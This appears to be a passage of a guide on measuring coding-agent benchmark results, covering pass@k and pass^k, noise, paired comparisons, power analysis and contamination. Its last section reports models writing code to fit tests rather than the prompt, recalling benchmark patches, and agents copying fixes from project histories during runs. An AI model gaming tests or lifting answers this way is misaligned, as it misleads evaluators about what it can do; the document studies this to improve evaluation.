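Treating 0.7 as the true probability of success, instead of counting, gives biased estimates of pass@3 and pass^3, meaning that they are wrong on average. Three attempts would all fail with probability $0.3^3$, so pass@3 would be $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$, and pass^3 would be $0.7^3 = 0.343$. But seven out of ten is only an estimate of the true probability, which might be 0.6 or 0.8.

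A smaller case shows the bias. If a model solves a task exactly half the time, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Suppose an evaluator makes two runs and estimates pass@2 from them:

| Successes in two runs | How likely | Shortcut | Counting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The shortcut for pass@k is too low on average because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same failed run twice. For the same reason, the shortcut for pass^k can count one success several times and is too high on average. With ten runs and a true success probability of 0.7, the shortcuts would average 0.953 for pass@3 instead of 0.973, and 0.386 for pass^3 instead of 0.343.

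The counting formula doesn't have this problem. Any three different runs are three independent attempts, so all three fail with probability $(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the true probability of success. This holds for each of the 120 choices, so the share of choices in which all three runs fail is also $(1-p)^3$ on average. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by adding up the formula's value for every possible number of successes, weighted by its probability.

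On a particular task, an unbiased estimate can still be further from the truth than a biased one. If the model's true probability of success on job ordering were exactly 0.7, then 0.973 would be right and 0.992 slightly too high. Averaging over a whole benchmark, though, tends to cancel out random errors but not a bias.

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make exactly $k$ runs per task and see whether any passes, as Kulal's group did. This is also unbiased, but each task counts as 0 or 1, so the score depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 runs per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. The pass^k metric came later, and Bjarnason and colleagues credit it to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users.

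### Two models that both score 70%

A steady model that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average score as an erratic model that has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 70% | 97.3% |
| pass^3 | 70% | 34.3% |
| pass@10 | 70% | more than 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 70% | 2.8% |

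One run per task can't distinguish the two models, because both would pass about 70% of the tasks. You need at least two runs per task to see that the erratic model passes different tasks each time.

The erratic model's score also varies more. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ tasks, the standard deviation of its score from one pass to the next is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

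With 500 tasks, this is about 2 points for the erratic model and zero for the steady one. Tasks that the model always solves or never solves add nothing to the sum, so scores near 100% can't move much between passes. For a model that averages 95.5% on Verified, the score Claude Mythos 5 reached, the standard deviation is at most 0.9 points. The larger variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured therefore matters more for difficult benchmarks than for the current leaders on Verified.

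### Where real models fall

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. If it had always got the same result on a given task, all three scores would have been 34.4%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would have been 87.9% and its pass^5 0.5%. The agent was therefore much steadier than its average score alone might suggest, but chance still decided a large share of its results.

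Those imaginary figures also show why nobody should calculate pass@5 from a benchmark's average score. Applying the shortcut to 34.4% gives 87.9%, which is 35 points too high, because the calculation treats all tasks as equally hard. The bias described earlier is small by comparison and goes in the other direction.

With nano-agent at the recommended temperature, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so fewer of its tasks had mixed results. It gained most from retries with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where five attempts raised its score by 24.9 points to 60.3%, still below its single-attempt average with nano-agent.

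Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on 100 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming puzzles. They gave each model two versions of the prompt, one detailed and one short, and ran each version five times per problem. Since there were exactly five runs, pass^5 is simply the share of problems that a model solved all five times. These are some of the results for the detailed prompt:

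| Model | pass@1 | pass^5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 50.0% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 |

The gaps tend to be largest for models with middling scores, because a model with a very high or very low score has little room for mixed results. Qwen-Turbo's small gap means only that it solved nearly the same third of the problems every time, not that it is a good model.

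Zhou and colleagues highlight that GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1-mini on average but loses to it on pass^5. This is weak evidence that the two measures rank models differently, because the gap on pass^5 is only two or three problems. With the short prompt, they tied on average and GPT-4.1 led on pass^5, 49% to 47%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a better example. With the detailed prompt, they were only one point apart on average, but Claude solved seven more problems in all five runs. With the short prompt, Claude led by 14 problems on pass^5.

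Newer agents are also inconsistent on difficult work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, has 284 tasks in which an agent answers questions about a project, writes tests or reorganises code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted each task three times. GPT-5.4 with Codex had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code had a lower pass@1, 41.9%, but the same pass^3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass@1 of 31.6%, more than six points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its pass^3 was 14.4%, almost level with Gemini's. Part of these drops may come from the grading, because a language model judges some of the requirements and may grade similar work inconsistently.

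### Choosing a measure

pass@1 estimates how often a single attempt works, which makes it the natural main score for a tool that people use once and then check. It can't show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. This matters because a user can learn to avoid the tasks that a steady model always fails, but has no such way to avoid an erratic model's failures.

pass@k suits a user who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can do this, and the gains can be large. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. But pass@k assumes that someone picks out the working program without fail. Chen and colleagues showed how much depends on this with a version of Codex that had extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and the benchmark's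 tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. Without those tests, choosing the program whose tokens the model had found most probable on average raised the score only to 44.5%.

Choosing among repeated runs can help even when the method of choosing is imperfect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored the result by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Rejecting any program that broke the task's data rules, and then keeping the best of three as scored on a visible set of flights, raised the score on hidden flights by 0.0081.

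pass@k also makes weak tests more damaging. If a wrong program has a 2% chance of slipping past the tests on each attempt, 100 attempts give it an 87% chance of doing so at least once. A very high pass@100 may therefore be partly due to lucky guesses.

pass^k is the right measure when the same job has to work every time and nobody checks the result, such as a nightly process that asks a model to write the same kind of database query. Unlike pass@k, it is very sensitive to faults in the harness. If 2% of correct runs fail because of a flaky test or a crashed container, a perfect model's pass^10 will be only 82%. A low pass^k is therefore a reason to check the failed runs before blaming the model.

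The pass^k score is the chance of completing the same task $k$ times in a row, not $k$ different tasks. The steady model has a higher pass^3 than the erratic one because it repeats its successes, but both have the same chance of completing three different tasks chosen at random from a large benchmark, which is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%.

As $k$ grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so a score can't be interpreted without its $k$, and scores with different values of $k$ aren't comparable. For most benchmarks, the main score should be pass@1 averaged over several runs, reported alongside pass@k and pass^k for a value of $k$ that matches a realistic use. The same runs can be used for all three scores as long as each task has at least $k$ of them.

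### Why the best temperature depends on k

For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. At a low temperature, a model keeps generating its most probable program. This works well for a single attempt, but if that program is wrong, another 99 attempts will mostly repeat the mistake. A higher temperature introduces errors into some programs that would have been right, but it also produces more variety, and pass@k requires only one of the k programs to be correct.

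Two invented tasks illustrate the effect. The method the model uses most often is right for task A and wrong for task B.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving task A in one run | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of solving task B in one run | 0.1% | 5% |
| pass@1 over both tasks | 47.6% | 32.5% |
| pass@100 over both tasks | 54.8% | 99.7% |

A comparison at one fixed temperature can therefore favour different models at different values of $k$. DeepSWE-preview is an exception to the pattern. Its pass@1 was much better at temperature 1 than at 0, perhaps because its makers recommend 1. Some models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, have no temperature setting. Zhou and colleagues couldn't run o4-mini at the 0.3 they used for the other 15 models, and they warn that its consistency may not be comparable with the others'. If the setting is available, an evaluator can try a few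 temperatures on separate practice tasks, choose one for each value of $k$ and publish it with the score.

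## How many runs and tasks it takes to tell two models apart

A model that scores 62% on a benchmark may be better than one that scores 60%, or it may have had lucky runs or tasks that happened to suit it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. After one run of each, one configuration led by 0.054, entirely because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the lead on that task vanished and the overall gap shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero.

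### Two kinds of uncertainty

The author of a benchmark could have picked other tasks of the same kind, and the model could have given other answers to the tasks it got. These two sources of luck are task noise and run noise. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, the model makes $K$ runs at each, and $p_i$ is its probability of solving task $i$. If the author drew the tasks at random from a large pool, the variance of the score is

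$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(p_i)$ is the task noise, which measures how much success rates differ between tasks. The other term is the run noise, the only part that extra runs reduce. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the model's true average over the pool. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is a 95% confidence interval. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true average.

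If a model solves half of 200 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, its average success rate is 60%. Each task's success rate $p_i$ is 0.3 away from that average, so $\text{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.09. The value of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09 for the easy tasks and 0.21 for the hard ones, which averages 0.15.

| Runs per task | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.15)/200}$ | 3.5 points |
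| 10 | $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.015)/200}$ | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | $\sqrt{0.09/200}$ | 2.1 points |

With one run per task, the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%. Even with unlimited runs, it would extend about 4 points either way.

A reader who only wants to know how the model does on these 200 tasks can ignore task noise, and ten runs then give a standard error of 0.9 points. Most readers also want to know how it does on similar tasks, so they need both terms. Even then the interval is approximate, because authors rarely draw tasks at random from a well-defined pool.

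How much repeated runs help depends on the benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the LeetCode results from the previous section. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little run noise to remove. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 39% in the example above. The temperature was 0.3, and at a higher temperature there would probably be more noise for repeated runs to remove.

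Zhou and colleagues also show that treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If both models attempt the same tasks, much of the task noise cancels out. An easy set of tasks raises both scores and barely changes the gap between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task, then calculating the standard error of those differences. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two success rates on task $i$, then

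$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(d_i) + \frac{r_A + r_B}{K}\right)}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two models' averages of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

Suppose the rival is 2 points better on every task, so it solves 92% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones on average. Then $d_i$ is the same for every task, so its variance is zero. The table compares the standard error of the gap when each model gets its own random set of 200 tasks and when both share one set.

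| Runs per task | Different tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 30 | 3.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |

Pairing reduces the standard error only a little when each task is run once, because run noise dominates. When each task is run 30 times, pairing reduces it by more than three quarters.

For single runs, anyone with the task-by-task results can compare two models by hand with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. Suppose the rival alone solved 30 of 500 tasks and the first model alone solved 20. The rival leads by 2 percentage points, but the difference of 10 tasks divided by $\sqrt{30+20}$ is 1.4, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

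Pairing works only if both models got the same task. Jarmak rejected one of her own designs because it changed the project's code for one system but not the other, even though the tasks had the same names.

### How many runs are enough

An evaluator can work out the necessary number of runs in advance with a power analysis. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equal models. That requires a true difference of at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For the 2-point gap on 200 shared tasks, the number of runs per task is

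$$K = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.15 + 0.146)}{200 \times 0.02^2} \approx 29$$

Each model therefore needs about 30 runs per task, or 12,000 runs in total for the two.

With one run per task, the evaluator would detect the gap about 8% of the time, and the better model would score lower in about 30% of comparisons. An observed gap would have to reach 7.5 points to count as significant, nearly four times the real gap. The improvements that small evaluations detect therefore tend to look larger than they are.

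For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that each agent needs 9 runs per task to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point, with the same power and significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. These estimates assume that an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark, about the middle of what they measured. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, the highest they observed, detecting a 1-point gain takes 51 runs. In the 200-task example it is 2.7 points, mainly because there are fewer tasks to average over.

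These estimates treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they show how many runs it takes to find the better agent on those tasks. They would apply to new tasks only if the gap were nearly the same on every task, as in the invented example. With 200 tasks, if the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of more than about 10 points, no number of runs can give 80% power to detect an average gain of 2 points, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

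A team that cares about only one task can only add runs. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that confirming the differences they observed would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. A larger model was clearly better on average, but comparing one run of each would still have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

### From assumed values to measurements

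These methods are standard in other sciences, but evaluations of language models mostly ignored them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made five recommendations:

1. Report standard errors.
2. Adjust them when questions are related.
3. Reduce run noise, for example by averaging several answers per question.
4. Compare models by their paired differences.
5. Use a power analysis to check whether the evaluation can answer the question.

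Using assumed but plausible values, Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advised against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At temperature 0, a model may always get a true-or-false question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get one wrong if it previously got it right 40% of the time. The variation between runs then becomes variation between questions, which more runs can't remove.

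In December 2025, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, replaced the assumptions with measurements from more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than the remaining task noise, so averaging over runs made small differences much easier to detect. These are Wang's figures for HumanEval's 164 problems, for models that score about 50%:

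| Comparison | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

The effect can be even larger for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training methods applied to the same starting model and found that task noise was about a sixth of run noise. Averaging results over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

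Wang also offers a rule of thumb for two models with similar scores and one run per task. The standard error of their paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the score and $N$ the number of tasks. In the 200-task example the rule gives 3.5 points, close to the exact 3.8. For two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified it gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points isn't significant. The rule has a few exceptions, but it is a quick way to judge most leaderboard gaps.

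Wang's results are compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that repetition helps little. The 14% from Zhou and colleagues refers to a single model's score, in which differences in difficulty between tasks dominate. Pairing removes much of that task noise, so run noise makes up a larger share of the total. Temperature matters as well. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding code, Wang found more task noise at temperature 0.2 and more run noise at 0.8. Pairing and repetition do not make up for a small benchmark. With 99 problems and five runs each, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, including the top three.

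Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for the standard error badly understates the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In the extreme case, if a model passes all 50 tasks of a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain.

### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Bayesian statistics avoids that absurd result. It starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely at first, 50 passes in 50 tasks imply a 95% probability that the true rate is above 94%.

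Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply this to each task separately and propose it as a replacement for pass@k. If a model passes $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, its estimated success rate is $(c+1)/(n+2)$, so seven passes in ten job-ordering runs give 8/12, or 0.67. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks, and a short formula gives its uncertainty.

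They object that pass@k has no comparably simple formula for uncertainty and that its rankings are unstable with few runs. They ranked 11 models on four mathematics contests. The Bayesian ranking settled after an average of about 44 runs per question on one contest and 27 on another, while pass@k needed about 70 and 49.

That test favours the Bayesian method. It treated the ranking by average success over 80 runs as the true ranking, so pass@k could score worse just because it measures something else. Hariri and colleagues prove that with equal prior probabilities, their method ranks models exactly as the average pass rate does. It therefore adds only a measure of uncertainty to a pass@1 ranking, and that measure covers only variation between runs.

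For users who can retry and check the results, pass@k can still be the better measure. Wang compares a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest with one that solves every task 10% of the time. The first model's average solve rate is five times as high, but only the second will eventually solve every task if it keeps retrying.

The equal prior also distorts scores when there are few runs. A model that passes all 200 tasks in a single run would get an estimate of 67%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 70%. With many runs, the method gives a reasonable interval for an average.

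### Related tasks count as clusters

Ten variations on job ordering provide less information than ten unrelated tasks, because a model that handles cycles badly will probably fail most of them together. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster has $m$ tasks and results within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

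If 200 tasks fall into 20 clusters of ten and results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is 3.7 times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated. The benchmark is only as precise as one with about 54 unrelated tasks.

Clusters rarely have equal sizes or a known correlation, so Miller calculates the standard error directly from the results:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\left(\sum_{i \text{ in cluster}} (s_i - \bar{s})\right)^2$$

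Here $s_i$ is the result on task $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average. Adding up the deviations within a cluster before squaring makes the total larger when related tasks succeed or fail together. On a reading test with several questions per passage, this tripled the standard error. The same formula works for paired differences.

Another method is to recalculate the result for thousands of random selections of whole clusters and see how much it varies. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 120 tasks from only 20 families. Qwen3.8-27B led Qwen3.6-27B by 5.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −5.6 to 17.5. Repeated runs don't add tasks either, so three runs at 175 LiveCodeBench problems still counted as 175 tasks.

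Several wordings of one prompt form a cluster, and tasks from the same software project probably do too. The original SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects. With so few clusters, any estimate of the standard error is rough. Wang did not correct for clusters, so the rule of thumb may be too optimistic for such benchmarks.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 2,000 runs of the model in the 200-task example. Ten runs at each task give a standard error of 2.3 points. One run at each of 2,000 similar tasks would give 1.1 points, because extra tasks reduce both kinds of noise. But someone would have to write and check another 1,800 tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that makes a score most precise for a given total cost:

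$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\text{Var}(p_i)} \times \frac{\text{cost of a task}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If a new task costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per task in the example is about six. A paired comparison usually has less task noise, so the best number is higher.

At least some tasks need a second run, because one run per task can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested a way to estimate this without running every task twice, using recorded results from 880 LiveCodeBench tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, they used one run for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random. They then used the number of tasks on which the two runs disagreed to bound the error in the score. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the resulting intervals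 for the score were narrower on average than with 1,100 runs picked at random, and the median reduction was 31%. The intervals apply only to the five recorded runs of those 880 tasks, not to new tasks.

If the tasks are fixed, the evaluator can also give more runs to those with the most variable results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a small pilot on every task and uses the results to divide up the remaining runs. Ideally, each task's share is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. If 80% of tasks give the same result on every run and the rest pass half the time, the ideal shares cut the variance from run noise by 80%. In the 200-task example, they cut it by only 4%. A short pilot can miss a task's variability, since a task with a 90% success rate passes both of two pilot runs 81% of the time.

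Skipping tasks saves money too, but it can change the verdict. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed evaluations to find what share of the tasks would have identified the same winner between two agents. A share was large enough if it met three conditions:

- Wrong verdicts stayed within 5%.
- Each project or subject area had roughly its usual share of the tasks.
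- No more than a quarter of comparisons remained undecided.

Detecting a lead of any size between two agents took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and 25% of those in τ-bench. It took 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and even 95% was not enough in SWE-bench Lite. Fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks were needed to tell whether an agent led by more than 5 or 10 points.

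*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) picks the tasks that best predict the score on the full benchmark. Only 22 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks predicted it with reasonable consistency from one run. Conn used a small selection of tasks to test revisions of an agent's instructions. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first, a difference clearly greater than chance (*p* = 0.008). It also scored 5.9 points higher, but that could easily be luck (*p* = 0.33). Conn recommends the method for developers testing changes to one agent, not for ranking models. Tasks that predicted past models' scores may also not predict those of new models.

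### What a report must state

Many published comparisons leave out the information needed to judge them. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, notes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test, and that error bars in AI companies' charts almost always show standard errors. A bar of one standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a chart needs a label showing which kind of error bar it uses.

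This table lists what a report should include, with the 200-task example filled in.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks, how the author chose them, and any clusters | 200 tasks drawn at random, all unrelated |
| Runs per task, and how many runs were lost | 30 for each model, none lost |
| Settings | Model versions, dates, prompts, temperature, agent software, tools, resource limits, and versions of the tasks and tests |
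| Scores with 95% intervals, and whether these apply to new tasks | 60% (55.7 to 64.3) and 62% (57.7 to 66.3), for new tasks |
| Paired difference with its 95% interval | 2.0 points (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Smallest difference the evaluation had 80% power to detect | About 2 points |

The interval for the paired difference excludes zero and shows that the rival is better, even though the intervals for the two scores overlap almost entirely. A reader who saw only the intervals for the scores would probably call the result a tie. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two scores alone, so evaluators should also publish each model's result on every task and run. If they ran only part of a benchmark, Huang recommends that they also state how they selected the tasks, how large a lead they required, and how many comparisons they allowed to remain undecided.

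## Scores inflated by known answers and by gaming the tests

Error bars account for luck. They don't reveal whether a model passed a task without solving it. In the job-ordering task, this could happen in three ways:

- The model learned a published solution during training, which is contamination.
- An agent found a solution during the run, for example on a website.
- The model wrote a program to fit the tests, and the program doesn't do what the prompt asks.

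Evaluators often use "reward hacking" to mean both looking up answers during a run and writing code to fit the tests. Weak tests also pass programs with ordinary mistakes, but a model that games the tests can exploit gaps that such mistakes would rarely slip through.

### Comparing older and newer tasks

*LiveCodeBench*, the collection of contest problems, records when each problem first appeared, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's models, released in September 2023, did worse on later LeetCode problems, and that GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, after its official cutoff. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable.

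A drop in scores on newer problems points to contamination only if those problems aren't harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) checks this with control models whose training data extend past the date of the last problem. These models could have seen every problem, so a drop in their scores reflects a change in difficulty. If a control model falls from 60% to 50% across some date and the model under test falls from 60% to 45%, contamination can explain only 5 points of the 15-point drop.

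For a version of DeepSeek-V3, this method left a gap of 5.1 points unexplained at the model's July 2024 cutoff, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. As a check only, the researchers also tried dividing dates in April and May 2024, and the unexplained gaps were larger, at 7.9 and 10.3 points. The model's training data may include many solutions from that spring and few later ones, but the researchers don't claim to have detected contamination.

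A model's training cutoff is probably a blurred boundary, partly because people start posting solutions soon after a contest ends and may keep discussing them for months. Training data that end in July can therefore contain a lot about a January contest and very little about one in June. A company's stated cutoff may also be wrong or incomplete. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that many models have several partial cutoffs, corresponding to different phases of training.

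Date splits also stop working once models are trained on newer data. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which *USA* (2026) still used in September 2026, ends in April 2025, so it has no problems newer than the training data of a model trained on data from 2026. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live apply date splits to repository tasks and regularly add new tasks. But a task taken from an accepted pull request has a public answer from the start, so it is unseen only by models that finished training before that answer appeared.

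The absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either. *InteractBench* (2026) compared scores on contest problems from before and after different years and found no sudden change for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff for eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months. Both results are weak evidence that the benchmarks were uncontaminated, because scores would also show no drop if the models had seen answers from all periods equally.

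### Asking for details that aren't in the prompt

An evaluator can also test whether a model can reproduce parts of a task that it hasn't been given. In February 2026, OpenAI ran this test on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 questioned the models. It had each task's ID, description, tests and developers' patch, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

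All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed:

- GPT-5.2 received the task's ID and part of a sentence from the issue. It wrote the developers' exact fix, including a condition about the password that the sentence didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function. It also quoted a comment from the code word for word and the four lines of code below it that the developers had removed.
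- Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID. It reproduced details of the issue and the patch, including the line numbers.

These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen the fixes. They don't show how much the scores rose, because OpenAI published no count of the affected tasks. Signs of recall also appeared in ordinary runs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. The model's reasoning included a remark that Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

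In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how many Verified tasks each model they tested seemed to recall. Human experts showed each model a task's issue piece by piece, without any of the project's code, and compared its answers with the hidden patch and tests. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes answers that only named the right files or functions, which a model familiar with the project could sometimes infer. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models reproduced parts of the patch or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain without contamination.

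Even this stricter figure doesn't measure how much memorization inflates the score. If a model remembers the patches for 18% of tasks but would have solved two thirds of those tasks anyway, its memory adds only 6 percentage points. A model may also benefit from having seen a patch it can't recite, so a failed probe doesn't rule out contamination.

### Changing the words or the code

If a model relies on memory, its score should fall when a task looks different but the problem stays the same. Chen and colleagues changed the Verified tasks in four ways. They rewrote the issue, reordered the definitions within files, rewrote code near the bug without changing its behaviour, and renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They made three versions of each task and averaged the results.

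| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

Gemini's larger drop isn't comparable with the others, because it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

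Rewording the issue had almost no effect, probably because the agent could still recognise the project from its code. Changing the names had a large effect. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

These drops show that agents benefit from familiar names, but the agents may not be remembering the answers. A programmer who has used Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it, and a name like `LedgerSuite` could be misleading. To test whether the changes themselves made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. But if it had lost the same share of its successes as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a loss that small.

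The most direct check is to search the training data, but outsiders rarely have access to it. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP that found gaps of 32–62.5% between performance on the problems most and least similar to the training data. Some of the gap may arise because common problems are easier. AI companies can search their own data, and Ganhotra writes that Anthropic reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that memorisation screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. The companies still report scores on these benchmarks.

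### Answers found during the run

An agent can look up an answer that its model never saw in training. The developers' fix for a repository task is usually online, and it may also be inside the environment. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that the SWE-bench Pro images contained each project's full history, including the commit with the solution.

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026 and added DeepSWE. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the switch but doesn't give a reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm removed the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks contain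 different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change in scores.

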